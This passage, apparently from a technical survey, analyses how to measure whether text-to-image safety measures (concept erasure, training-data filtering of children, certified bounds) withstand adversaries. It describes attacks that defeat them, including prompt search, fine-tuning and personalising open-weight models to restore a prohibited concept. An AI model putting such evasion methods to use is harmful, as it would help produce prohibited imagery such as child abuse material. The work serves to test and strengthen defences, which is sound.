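These bounds hold only if the evaluator fixes the number of images in advance and reports every run. An adversary with a true win rate of 0.2% will fail to win in 1,500 queries about one time in twenty. If a developer repeats the test up to 14 times with new noise and publishes only a run without a win, the model has about an even chance of appearing to pass. Testing many adversaries causes a similar problem, because some of the 95% bounds will probably be wrong. To be 95% confident that the bounds for 20 adversaries all hold, the evaluator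 needs about twice as many images without a win for each adversary.

### When some prompts work better than others

The formula for Q can give a misleading result when some prompts are good and others are bad, just as it can when fine-tuning runs vary in this way. Suppose half of the adversary's prompts produce a cat in a hat 60% of the time, and the other half never do. An adversary who draws a new prompt for every query has r = 30% and needs nine queries. One who keeps using a good prompt needs only four, and one who keeps using a bad prompt never wins.

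An adversary can also draw new prompts until one wins, then keep using that prompt. The first win comes no sooner, but getting 100 winning images then takes about 170 queries on average instead of 333.

Suppose half of the prompts never work and the other half work 60% of the time. An evaluator who generates one image from each of 100 prompts can't distinguish this mixture from a set of prompts that all work 30% of the time. Ten images from each of 10 prompts would show the mixture clearly, since the bad prompts would produce no wins and the good ones about six each. Creţu and colleagues generated one image from each of the 900 prompts on their list for each filtered model. That suits estimating the average, but it can't show whether a few prompts work almost every time.

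However, repeating prompts makes the estimate of the average r less precise. If seven of the 10 prompts happened to be good, the measured win rate would be about 42% instead of 30%. In this example, 100 images from 10 prompts estimate the average r only about as precisely as 21 independent images, so the Clopper–Pearson interval would be far too narrow. The evaluator can instead recalculate r many times from random selections of prompts, keeping each prompt's images together, and report how much the results vary, but even this is only rough with 10 prompts. It's better to use many prompts once each to estimate the average, then test the most successful ones again with new noise.

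### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

To correct a win rate for a detector's errors, let f be the share of images it flags, s the share of true cases it finds, and e the share of other images it wrongly flags. Then

f = s × r + e × (1 − r), so r = (f − e) / (s − e).

Suppose the detector flags 2% of the images, finds 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1.5% of the rest. The true win rate is (0.02 − 0.015) / (0.90 − 0.015), or about 0.6%. Most of the flagged images are false alarms, and Q is about 529 instead of 149.

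This correction depends heavily on e, which the evaluator also has to estimate. If the 1.5% comes from 15 false alarms in 1,000 harmless images, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.5%. At 0.8%, r is about 1.3% and Q about 230. At 2% or more, false alarms alone would account for every flagged image, and there would be no evidence that the adversary had ever won.

If the concept is harmless, people can check the flagged images, only 30 in a set of 1,500. This removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the wins that the detector missed. With a detector that finds 90% of true cases, 1,500 images without a confirmed win support a Q of about 1,350. This figure assumes that the detector misses images at random. If it never recognises drawings, the test cannot measure how often the model draws the concept, however many images it includes.

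### The least-action audit

Counting wins takes many samples when wins are rare, so an evaluator might hope to learn something about r from inside the model. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) proposes a way to do this for concept erasure, called least-action auditing. The method adds a push at each step of generation and searches for the weakest pushes that make an erased model produce the concept. The "barrier" is the total effort, half the sum of the squared pushes. A low barrier means that weak pushes are enough to make the model produce the concept.

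Two detectors must agree that the concept has appeared, since a search against a single detector may find pictures that merely fool it.

If the search were perfect and the pushes could respond to chance events during generation, the barrier would be the smallest possible effort and would equal −ln r, where r is the win rate. A win rate of 1% would give a barrier of 4.6, and each increase of 2.3 would mean the concept was ten times rarer. The practical search is much cruder, so Zhu uses the barriers only to rank models.

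Zhu tested four erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE and ESD featured in the attacks described earlier. RECE repeats a formula-based edit like UCE's, and SLD leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model away from unsafe content during generation. Zhu generated 1,500 images from each model with prompts that asked for the concept. The leak rate is the share in which a detector found it, and the detectors used for this count played no part in calculating the barriers. For nudity, the results were as follows, with Q calculated from the leak rates:

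| Erasure method | Barrier | Leak rate | 95% interval | Query count Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 0 | 88.2% | 86.5–89.8% | 2 |
| SLD | About 0 | 85.5% | 83.7–87.3% | 2 |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 14.6–18.4% | 17 |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% | 8.3–11.4% | 30 |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 0.9–2.1% | 213 |

Leak rates varied widely between objects. After erasure with UCE, the model still produced churches in 85.9% of images and parachutes in 21.4%. With RECE, the rates were 7.0% and 1.3%, and the detector found no golf balls in 1,500 images.

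Across 18 combinations of a concept and an erasure method, the rank correlation between barrier and leak rate was −0.76. A value of −1 would mean that a higher barrier always went with a lower leak rate, and 0 would mean no relationship. In all 18 of Zhu's comparisons between two methods on the same concept, the method with the higher barrier leaked less.

This last result is less impressive than it sounds because 11 of the 18 comparisons involved SLD, which has almost no barrier and leaks nearly everything. A simpler measure, the distance between the edited weights and the original ones, predicted the order almost as well, getting 18 of 19 pairs right. But it requires the original weights, and it can't assess SLD, which doesn't change the weights.

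The barriers cannot be used as probabilities. Taken literally, ESD's barrier of 75.5 would mean a win rate of about 1 in 10³³, but the model produced the prohibited concept in nearly one image in ten. Zhu explains that the search finds one way of reaching the concept, but there may be an easier one. Giving the search two and a half times as many steps lowered barriers by roughly 40% to 50%. So although a low barrier is evidence of a weakness, a high one does not guarantee that the concept is blocked. With UCE, for example, the barrier for gas pumps was 286, higher than RECE's for nudity, yet the model produced gas pumps in 26% of images.

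The leak rates also depended on the detector. The main nudity detector detects exposed body parts. When Zhu ran a second detector, which classifies the whole image, on the same images, the rate for ESD fell from 9.8% to 3.5%, while the rate for UCE rose from 16.4% to 20.2%. An evaluator would report Q = 30 for ESD with the first detector and Q = 85 with the second. A third detector flagged far more images than either. All three still ranked the methods they scored in the same order.

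The order was less consistent when the methods had similar results. On 931 less explicit prompts, RECE scored slightly lower than ESD with the main detector (1.4% against 1.9%) but slightly higher with the second (4.3% against 3.9%). Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

Zhu also applied the correction for detector error, assuming the main detector finds 90% to 98% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% to 5% of other images. The corrected rate for UCE is between 12.3% and 17.3%, close to the measured rate. For RECE it is between 0% and 0.45%, so every flagged image could be a false alarm. Zhu describes RECE as having a certified leak of at least 0.9%, but that is a minimum for the share of images flagged, not the share that show nudity.

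The choice of prompts affected the leak rate more than sampling error did. SLD's leak rate was 85.5% on the explicit prompts and 14.1% on the less explicit ones. The explicit test rotated through four prompts, so its narrow intervals apply to those four and may not hold for others.

Zhu used images and pushes from the audit to develop a further edit to the UCE model. This edit cut the model's nudity leak from 16.2% to zero in 1,500 images with new noise, though the second detector still flagged 0.13% of them. By the zero-win rule, even zero leaks in 1,500 images would support a Q of about 1,500 at most, and only for an adversary who uses similar prompts.

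The audit takes one to five minutes on a powerful graphics processor, about as long as generating and checking 1,500 images, so it saves little time when wins are common enough to count. It would be most useful for much lower win rates, but 17 of the 18 leak rates Zhu used to test it were above 1%, so it isn't yet known whether the ranking holds at those rates. Zhu, the sole author, tested the audit mainly on a model from 2022, with a small check on a compressed relative. Prompt attacks still succeeded against some models with high barriers, so the audit can't replace a search for adversarial prompts.

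### Estimating win rates too low to count

Researchers have two main ways to estimate a very small probability without waiting for the event to happen by chance. The first, importance sampling, changes the system so that the event becomes common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an altered image model produces a cat in a hat half the time, and each of these pictures is 500,000 times more likely to come from the altered model than from the original. The evaluator counts each picture as 1/500,000 of a win, so the estimate for the original model is 0.5 / 500,000, or one in a million.

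Zhu used the pushes from the audit in this way on a toy system that generates points in a plane. One event never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples, and Zhu used importance sampling to estimate its probability at 2.9 in a billion. Zhu did not use the method to estimate the win rate for an image model.

The second approach, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The evaluator scores each sample by how close it comes to the event, keeps the closest tenth, makes random variations of those, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the samples clear each of six thresholds, the event has a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 samples at each stage, the evaluator scores several thousand samples in total, including the variations. Ordinary sampling would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the event once.

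Tests of these methods on neural networks have mostly used language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out the problem and compares two kinds of method on small models. Importance sampling, which looked for inputs that trigger the rare output, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal numbers, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

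Parulekar and Liu (2026) later tested such methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimating how often small language models would choose a particular word when given random text. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using about four billion samples per type of text. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no text that made the model choose the word, so it estimated a probability of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had avoided such zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real system doesn't have.

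An estimate of zero is the most dangerous error in a security game, because it implies that the adversary can never win. The extrapolation method overestimated instead, especially for the rarest words. Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method was more accurate on average, but its errors varied more from word to word. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error does more harm. For a prohibited image, missing a real risk is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so a method that tends to overestimate is preferable.

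These results may not carry over to image models. The language models had at most four layers, and the event was a single word. Parulekar and Liu also warn that their method searches among the model's internal states, some of which real text might never produce. They describe their estimates as evidence to combine with other tests, not as certified limits.

Work by Angell and colleagues (2026), as Parulekar and Liu describe it, is closer to the image game. They estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to the same repeated request. They steer a copy of the model towards unsafe answers, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the original would give them. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original to fail. An evaluator could try the same with an image model and a fixed prompt, provided that the labelling function can correctly recognise the rare images that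 contain the prohibited concept.

Importance sampling can also give a lower bound on r. If its estimates are correct on average and never negative, an estimate can exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. An estimate of one in a million therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that r is at least 5 in 100 million, which is just high enough to fail the 20-year limit at 10 seconds an image. A low estimate gives no comparable upper bound, because the altered model may have missed the easiest way to produce the image.

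## A full evaluation: image models trained without pictures of children

Rare-event methods are unnecessary when the adversary wins often, as it did when Creţu and colleagues carried out every step of their game. They tested whether a developer can stop a text-to-image model from producing child sexual abuse material by removing pictures of children from its training data. They used "a child wearing glasses" as a stand-in for the prohibited concept, built the filter, trained the models, ran the adversaries and had people judge the images.

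The advice they were testing appears in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the non-profit Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human and several technology companies. *Safety by Design* advises developers of open-source models to do their best not to include both pictures of children and adult sexual content in the training data. It rates the expected impact as "significant", defined there as "a game-changing intervention". Thorn and its co-authors also expect the separation to hinder people who fine-tune a model as well as people who only prompt it.

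Polgar, in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, lists ten companies that committed to the document's principles: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The principles are looser than the detailed advice. They commit developers to addressing the risk of having adult content and depictions of children in one dataset, but not to any particular method. A company could keep its pledge by removing only the adult content. Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support the recommendations without disclosing which measures they have adopted or how well these work.

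### Finding the pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues used two collections of captioned web images. CC3M has about 2.3 million pictures of many subjects, with carefully cleaned captions. LAION-Face has 34.3 million pictures in which software detected a face, and its captions are mostly as they appeared on the web.

The researchers compared more than 20 methods of detecting children on pictures that people had already labelled. They used 10,000 CC3M pictures of people, of which 1,675 showed a child, and 2,000 LAION-Face pictures, of which 237 did. Some methods estimated people's ages from faces or bodies, some used a model that answers questions about images, and others used only the caption. The most thorough methods combined the picture and the caption. For each kind of evidence, the table gives the method that found the most children.

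| Evidence used | CC3M: children found | CC3M: other pictures wrongly flagged | LAION-Face: children found | LAION-Face: other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Captions helped because they sometimes mentioned a child the image detector had missed. But if a combined method flags every picture that either part flags, it also produces the false alarms of both. On CC3M, the caption part matched strings of letters even inside longer words, so it flagged "celebration", which contains "brat".

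The researchers filtered CC3M with the method that worked best on it. They used the same method on LAION-Face, because the best method for that dataset would have cost about $23,400 and taken nearly 12,000 days if it processed the pictures one at a time. The CC3M method found only 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face and wrongly flagged 18.1% of the other pictures. The detection rate of about 94% that Koltermann reports therefore applies only to CC3M.

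Even a filter with a high detection rate can miss many pictures. CC3M contained roughly 160,000 pictures of children, and the filter missed about 9,800 of them. LAION-Face contained about 4.1 million, and the filter missed about 519,000. After filtering, about one in 170 pictures in CC3M and one in 50 in LAION-Face showed a child. In a collection of two billion images with the same share of pictures of children as CC3M, a filter that detected 93.9% of those pictures would miss more than eight million.

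The filter also removed many pictures without children. It deleted about 27% of each dataset, although children appear in only about 7% of CC3M and 12% of LAION-Face. By these estimates, there was no child in about three in four of the pictures removed from CC3M and about three in five of those removed from LAION-Face.

### Training the models and choosing the adversaries

The researchers trained two models from scratch on each dataset, one with the filter and one without. They used the design of Stable Diffusion 1.x because offenders commonly use it. Within each pair, the models had the same starting weights, training procedure, random noise and data order. Any large difference between them should therefore come from the filter.

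Given the same prompt and noise, the filtered and unfiltered models often produced pictures with the same pose, clothing and background, but the person looked older in the filtered model's version.

The researchers trained only the denoising network from scratch and reused a text encoder. That encoder had already learned from captions that mentioned children, so even the filtered models had some indirect information about children.

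Four kinds of adversary attacked the filtered models:

- The first drew prompts from a fixed list of 900 and left the model unchanged.
- The second also left the model unchanged, but used an automated search to improve its prompts.
- The third fine-tuned the model on ordinary pictures of children, then used prompts from the list.
- The fourth personalised the model to a particular child, then asked for that child wearing glasses.

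The researchers also ran the first and fourth adversaries against the unfiltered models as a baseline. The third adversary didn't need examples of the stand-in concept, because the filtered data still contained adults with glasses and fine-tuning only had to reintroduce children. This adversary represents an offender who has no abuse material to train on.

For personalisation, the researchers chose three child actors who became famous after the datasets were collected. They first checked that the models couldn't draw these children when given their names.

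People recruited online rated 2,400 images from the other experiments by how confident they were that each showed a child wearing glasses. Each rater saw 12 images, all from the same experiment, so that an image from one model couldn't affect how they judged an image from another. A rating of at least "slightly confident" on the seven-point scale described earlier counted as a win. The five internal raters judged another 120 images from the personalised models.

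### How often the adversaries won

Every adversary produced the stand-in concept. The ages in the table are the raters' average estimates for images that counted as wins. The query counts (Q) for the prompt search again exclude the images generated during each search.

| Model and adversary | Images per dataset | Q, CC3M | Q, LAION-Face | Average age, CC3M | Average age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
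| Unfiltered, prompt list | 100 | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, prompt list | 900 | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, prompt search | 100 | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered and fine-tuned, prompt list | 100 | Baseline + 1 | Baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Koltermann estimates that filtering adds up to about 10 queries to the attacker's effort, which implies a baseline of about two for CC3M. The attacker wins on at least 78% of queries when Q is 2 and on 22% to 24% when Q is 12. The filter therefore cut the win rate by a factor of three or four, but at 10 seconds an image, the extra queries delay the attacker by less than two minutes.

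The raters' confidence was also 2.38 points lower on CC3M for the filtered model than for the unfiltered one with the same list of prompts, after the researchers allowed for differences in style, realism and image quality. On LAION-Face, it fell by 2.06 points. These are large drops on a scale from −3 to 3, so filtering clearly had an effect, but it didn't make success rare enough to matter to someone who can discard failed images.

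Fine-tuning removed most of the protection. Raters were still significantly less confident about images from the fine-tuned models than about those from the unfiltered models, by 0.90 points on CC3M and 0.42 on LAION-Face. But the attacker needed at most one more query than with an unfiltered model. Even that difference may be due to chance, because each estimate is based on 100 images. For example, if 70 of 100 images were wins, the 95% interval for Q would run from 2 to 4.

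Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives closed-weight models limited protection and open-weight models none. "Almost none" would be more accurate for open models, since fine-tuning didn't fully restore the raters' confidence or the children's apparent ages, but the difference matters little in practice. The finding contradicts Thorn's expectation that separating the material would have a major effect against fine-tuning. This is a particular problem because the detailed advice was written for open models, where the filter did worst.

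The results for personalised models are less certain. The researchers found no significant effect of filtering on whether raters saw a child wearing glasses, or on whether they recognised the particular child. But this comparison used only 30 images from each kind of model on each dataset, 10 for each actor. On CC3M, raters were 0.36 points less confident about the filtered model's images, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 points less to 0.1 points more. The filter could therefore have had an effect nearly as large as the one that remained after fine-tuning. On LAION-Face, raters were slightly more confident about the filtered model's images.

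### Changes in apparent age and style

Filtering changed how old the children in the images looked, as well as how often the models drew them. With the prompt list, the children in winning images looked 7.9 years older on CC3M and 7.3 years older on LAION-Face, after the same allowances for style and quality. The prompt search reduced the gap to about 6.5 years on both datasets. Fine-tuning reduced it to 2.6 years on CC3M and 3.3 years on LAION-Face. The LAION-Face figure is slightly higher than the "less than 3 years" in the paper's summary of the results.

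One possible explanation, which the researchers didn't test, is that the detectors missed teenagers more often than small children. The children left in the training data would then be older, on average, than those removed. The model might also be using what it learned from pictures of young adults. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring the filter's detection rate for each age group.

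Images of older-looking children still count as wins under the legal definition. The reported Q values don't show how many queries an offender who wants younger children would need, but the researchers could calculate this from their age ratings.

The style of the images changed less consistently. On CC3M, the odds that raters saw a winning image as a doll or an artwork instead of a photograph of a person were about five times higher for the fine-tuned model than for the unfiltered one. On LAION-Face, these odds rose significantly only when the attacker used the prompt list on the filtered model and asked for a photorealistic picture. An adversary who wants photographs may therefore find a filtered model harder to use, even when raters agree that the images show the concept.

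### Starting from a perfect filter

All these models were trained on some pictures of children, so a better detector might have changed the result. To test whether a perfect filter would withstand fine-tuning, Creţu and colleagues used their Pokémon stand-in, a cat-like character called Sprigatito that was released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model's training data therefore contained no pictures of Sprigatito, just as if a perfect filter had removed them.

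Prompting alone never produced the character Sprigatito. The researchers tried its name and 20 written descriptions, repeating each description five times. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito from an image search, the model began to draw the character wearing glasses.

The name might have helped, since "gatito" is Spanish for "little cat" and the model had already learned about cats. So the researchers scrambled the name's letters and repeated the fine-tuning. The model produced the character again, but it couldn't reliably add glasses until they fine-tuned more of its components. Sprigatito then wore glasses in 87 of 100 images with the real name and 85 of 100 with the scrambled one. Either rate gives Q = 2.

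This is strong evidence that a clean training set doesn't prevent someone who has the weights and examples of a concept from adding it later. One author, rather than outside raters, judged these images, but the success rates are so high that a few mistaken labels wouldn't change the conclusion.

The test gives less evidence about whether a perfect filter would protect a closed model. With no wins in about 100 images, the 95% upper bound on the win rate is about 3%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of success within a few dozen queries. The researchers also didn't run their automated prompt search on this model.

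A cartoon character is also a poor substitute for children in this part of the test. Sprigatito has a specific design that a model is unlikely to produce by chance, whereas a child looks much like a small adult. A model trained without pictures of children might get close by combining adult faces with what it has learned about size and proportion. The Sprigatito result doesn't show how often that would succeed.

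### Effects on playgrounds, mothers and women

A usable filter must not make the model worse at producing other concepts. Thorn's document warned that cleaning the data too aggressively could reduce a model's abilities in unrelated areas. Creţu and colleagues first checked for this by comparing filtered and unfiltered models on four sets of test images, using CMMD, an automatic score of how far a model's images are from real ones. The score got significantly worse in two of the eight comparisons, by 3% and 5%, both for the CC3M model.

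An overall score can hide damage to particular concepts, so the researchers also had each model generate 50 images of a playground, 50 of a mother and 50 of a woman, and asked people to rate the images. These three concepts often appear alongside children.

| Prompt | Effect of filtering on CC3M | Effect of filtering on LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | No significant change | Much harder to produce |
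| Mother | Easier to produce, and the women looked 12.5 years older | Women looked 8.8 years older, and more images looked like artworks or dolls |
| Woman | No significant change | More images looked like artworks or dolls |

On LAION-Face, raters' confidence that an image showed a playground fell by 2.28 points, about as much as their confidence in the stand-in concept. The researchers suggest that removing the children also removed most of the playgrounds, because every picture in that dataset contains a face and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, so many pictures of empty playgrounds remained.

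The unfiltered models often drew mothers holding babies. With the filter, the babies disappeared, as intended, but the women also became older, probably because mothers pictured with small children are younger than mothers in general, so the filter removed the younger ones. Mothers also became easier for the CC3M model to draw, perhaps because a woman alone is a simpler subject than a woman with a baby.

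Filtering did not significantly change the apparent ages of women generated with the prompt "woman" on either dataset, although the paper's introduction also suggests that it makes young women harder to obtain with that prompt. The researchers noticed more head coverings in pictures of mothers, but didn't measure the increase.

The researchers trained another model on each dataset, using a filter that raised fewer false alarms, to see whether this would avoid these problems. On LAION-Face, this filter wrongly flagged 7.8% of pictures without children instead of 18.1%, and still found 86.1% of the children. The mothers no longer looked significantly older, and pictures of women were no longer significantly more stylised. Playgrounds were still much harder to produce, so false alarms can't explain all of the damage.

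On CC3M, the gentler filter caused new problems. It made playgrounds significantly harder to produce, which the stronger filter had not done, and it made pictures of mothers more stylised. The playground result is odd because the gentler filter had fewer false alarms. Chance differences between training runs could partly explain it, since the researchers trained only one model with each filter. The main finding about the stand-in concept is less open to this objection because the effect was large and appeared on both datasets.

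### Whether larger models would be harder to misuse

Creţu and colleagues trained each of their main models for about five days on four graphics processors, and the models produced only low-resolution images. The developers of Stable Diffusion used hundreds of processors for a total of tens of thousands of hours of computing time, and trained on billions of images. The researchers wanted to measure the difference a filter makes, and for that the models only had to draw recognisable children. The results don't show how easily the latest commercial models can produce a prohibited concept, and the researchers don't claim that they do.

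The researchers expect filtering to work even less well on larger models. If a filter misses a fixed share of the pictures of children, it will leave more of them in a larger dataset. Larger models are also better at generalising from their training data. In the study, Q fell from 12 on CC3M to 9 on LAION-Face, which has 15 times as many pictures. Each figure is based on 900 images, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

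But the two datasets differ in other ways too. LAION-Face consists entirely of pictures with faces, so it is better suited to teaching a model what people look like. The filter also missed 12.7% of the children in LAION-Face, compared with 6.1% in the other dataset. Either difference could have lowered Q even if dataset size had no effect. The researchers' prediction is plausible, but to confirm it they would need to filter small and large samples of the same dataset with equal accuracy.

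It also isn't clear whether a model's ability depends on the number of remaining examples or on their share of the data. If the number matters, a filter that misses eight million pictures will probably fail badly, but if the share matters, a filter with the same detection rate might do no worse on a large dataset than on a small one.

Another limitation is that training-data filtering was tested on its own. A closed service would normally also check prompts and outputs. Suppose an output filter blocks 99% of the prohibited images, and the unprotected model would produce one on 80% of queries. The attacker then needs 373 queries. If removing children from the training data lowers the model's rate to 23%, the attacker needs 1,301. The training filter therefore adds more than 900 queries, compared with about 10 without the output filter, which might give the provider time to notice. This calculation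 assumes that the output filter catches images from both models equally well. It could do worse on the filtered model, whose older-looking children may be harder to recognise as children.

### A smaller experiment on combining concepts

Some of the pictures that the filter missed probably showed children wearing glasses, so the filtered models may have learned the combination directly. An experiment by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rules this out. They trained image models on photographs of celebrities with a particular hair colour but no glasses, and of others with glasses but a different hair colour, so no training picture combined the two. Each training set had 4,000 pictures with the chosen hair colour and between 64 and 4,000 with glasses.

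With 750 pictures of people in glasses, about 0.1% of the generated images showed a blonde person wearing glasses. With 1,000, the rate was 1.5%, so Q fell from about 3,000 to 199. Such a sharp rise in the rate is encouraging for filtering because it suggests that a developer might block a combination without removing every example.

However, the way the researchers generated the images made a large difference. In a second test, with black hair instead of blonde, they steered the model towards one concept and then the other. With only 64 pictures of people with glasses, the combination appeared in 9% of images, and with 250 it appeared in 27%. The two tests aren't directly comparable because the hair colour changed, but the gap is so large that the steering method probably explains most of it. A developer who tested only the first method could conclude that 750 examples were safe.

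These results don't show how thorough a filter on a real dataset would have to be, because the outcome could depend on either the number of prohibited pictures left in the training data or their share of it. The combination appeared at 64 pictures, which made up 1.6% of the training data in the smaller experiment. Creţu and colleagues' training sets still contained far more pictures of children than that, with 9,800 in the filtered CC3M data and 519,000 in the filtered LAION-Face data. But those pictures made up only 0.6% of the CC3M data, a smaller share than any Kale and colleagues tested, and 2.1% of the LAION-Face data, slightly above the share at which the combination appeared. Repeating the experiment with several sizes of dataset could separate the effects of number and share.

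*Position* has eight authors, three of whom work at Thorn, including Portnoff. The paper accepts that partial filtering isn't enough to prevent abuse material, and says it is still an open problem how far such filtering can limit what a model can depict. It also calls for models designed so that they can't combine certain concepts, and for defences against fine-tuning that developers can build without access to illegal images. It describes the misuse of open-source models as the most urgent problem.

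## What can be proved: certificates and impossibility theorems

The evaluation by Creţu and colleagues had a clear result because every adversary won. If none had, the evaluator would have wanted a proof that adversaries rarely succeed. Researchers offer two kinds of proof about defences. A certificate bounds the probability that a particular model fails, while an impossibility theorem shows that a whole type of defence can't work for every model. A particular model can have a good certificate even if its type of defence fails in general.

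### Bounding how often an erased model produces the concept

Mansi and colleagues certify models from which a developer has erased a concept. The text encoder turns a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Instead of listing prompts, the researchers consider a region of embeddings around a prompt that names the concept. If x_c is that prompt's embedding and the columns of U_c are directions related to the concept, the neighbourhood is

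S = {x_c + U_c α : ‖α‖ ≤ ρ},

which contains every point within a distance ρ of x_c along those directions.

The evaluator chooses a probability distribution over the neighbourhood, draws an embedding from it, and generates an image using that embedding and fresh noise. The probability that this image shows the concept is p\*. In the security game, p\* is the win rate of one adversary, who leaves the model unchanged and draws embeddings from the chosen distribution. The certificate is a number B for which p\* ≤ B with 99% confidence.

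The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a simple classifier to separate embeddings of prompts about the concept from embeddings of unrelated prompts. Its weights give a direction in which to move embeddings.
2. Take 600 new prompts about the concept and move each embedding along this direction by random distances, which gives about 230 variants of each prompt and 138,156 in total.
3. Use a second classifier to check whether each moved embedding still encodes the concept. Let a be the share that don't.
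4. Generate 12,270 images from embeddings that passed the check, about 20 per prompt. Let b be the share in which an image classifier finds the concept.
5. Add a, b and an allowance for errors.

The researchers add *a* because they don't generate images from embeddings that fail the check and, to be safe, assume that all of them would produce the concept.

The allowance for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality. In n independent trials, the true rate exceeds the measured rate by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). With 12,270 images and ε = 1.5 percentage points, this probability is 0.4%. The classifiers also make mistakes, and one that is wrong 7% of the time can misstate a rate by up to 7 points. The researchers therefore add both classifiers' measured error rates, e₁ and e₂, with a sampling margin for each. The full bound is

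B = a + b + e₁ + e₂ + 4 points,

where the 4 points are the sum of four sampling margins. The chances that the individual margins are too small add up to 1%, which gives the 99% confidence.

Mansi and colleagues work through an example with violent images and SDXL-Turbo, a fast image model, before any erasure:

| Part of the bound | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Moved embeddings that failed the check (a) | 26.8 |
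| Images in which the classifier found violence (b) | 15.8 |
| Error rate of the embedding classifier (e₁) | 13.4 |
| Error rate of the image classifier (e₂) | 13.7 |
| Sampling margins | 4.0 |
| Bound (B) | 73.7 |

Only 15.8 of the 73.7 points come from images that the classifier flagged. The rest covers what the researchers didn't test or couldn't measure exactly, so the true rate could be far lower than the bound.

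With these settings, the method can't certify a failure rate low enough to meet a strict time limit. Even with perfect classifiers and no observed failures, the margins would leave a bound of 4%, which guarantees only Q = 74 queries, or about 12 minutes at 10 seconds an image. A sharper formula would help, because Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin whether failures are common or rare. For 12,270 images without a detection, the calculation for an adversary who never wins gives a margin of 0.045 percentage points, instead of 1.5, at the same confidence. But generating more images can't remove the classifiers' own errors.

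The error rates must also hold for the images in the audit. A classifier that is accurate on clear pictures may do worse on pictures from an erased model, where the concept may be distorted or only partly visible.

### What the certificate covers

Mansi and colleagues' definition bounds an average, so a few inputs could still produce the concept every time, even though they write that the bound holds "uniformly over the concept neighbourhood". If 1% of the embeddings drawn from the chosen distribution always produced the concept and the rest never did, a certificate of 5% would be correct, but an attacker who found one of that 1% would need only a single query.

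The experiments also test much less than the general definition allows, because they move each embedding along a single direction. An SDXL-Turbo prompt embedding has 77 positions with 2,048 numbers each, so the certificate covers 600 line segments in a space with 157,696 dimensions. The sampling calculation is valid for those 600 prompts because the researchers draw a new distance and new noise for each trial, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with 600 other prompts.

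Some points on these segments may not match any prompt that a person could type. The bound can therefore include failures that a customer of a closed service couldn't cause, and leave out prompts outside the segments that the customer could use.

An automated search did find such prompts. It succeeded 50.2% of the time against SD-Turbo after MACE had erased artistic styles, compared with a certified bound of 42.7%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the search drew on prompts outside the certified distribution. Mansi and colleagues note that successful prompts of this kind were mostly meaningless strings and call them unrealistic. In a security game, however, a meaningless prompt that works still counts as a win for the attacker, who can find it with search software. Mansi and colleagues suggest training the first classifier on such prompts, which would extend the certificate towards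 known attacks but not necessarily towards new ones.

The certificate also applies only to one fixed set of weights. If someone fine-tunes the model, the evaluator has to compute a new certificate. An attacker can alter an open-weight model in unlimited ways, so certifying the released version doesn't limit what the attacker can do after changing it.

### Why a bound above the attack success rate proves little

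Mansi and colleagues tested six erasure methods on two models. They covered 10 artistic styles, 10 celebrities and three kinds of harmful content, and averaged the results within each of these categories. In 32 of the 36 combinations of a model, a method and a category, the bound exceeded the success rate of every attack they ran. These four combinations, all for SD-Turbo, show the range:

| Erasure method and category | Strongest attack | Certified bound |
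|---|---|---|
| SSD, celebrities | 13.3% | 65.2% |
| UCE, harmful content | 48.3% | 49.2% |
| UCE, artistic styles | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| MACE, artistic styles | 50.2% | 42.7% |

The reported gap between the bounds and attack success rates averages 16.2 percentage points across all attacks, including weak ones. For only the strongest attack in each combination, the average gap is 11.4 points, and the gap is less than 4 points in half of the combinations.

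Attacks can seriously underestimate how often a model still produces the concept, as Mansi and colleagues conclude and their experiment with longer searches showed. The gap between the bound and the attack results is not further evidence of this. An upper bound can be high because the model fails often or because the bound is loose. A certificate of 100% would be true of every model and would exceed the result of any attack that sometimes fails. For SSD and celebrities, the true rate under the certified distribution could be close to 65% or far below it. Reporting b separately would help readers tell which, since it is the only part of the bound that comes from images showing the concept.

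Some of the reported bounds also look too low for the formula. On SD-Turbo, the two classifiers had average error rates of 5.8% and 6.9%. With the 4 points for sampling, the bound should be at least about 16.7%, even with no observed failures. Yet five of the 18 bounds for this model lie between 5.1% and 10.5%, and Mansi and colleagues don't explain why. The classifiers may have been much more accurate for those concepts. If the reported bounds instead leave out the classifier errors, the theorem doesn't support them.

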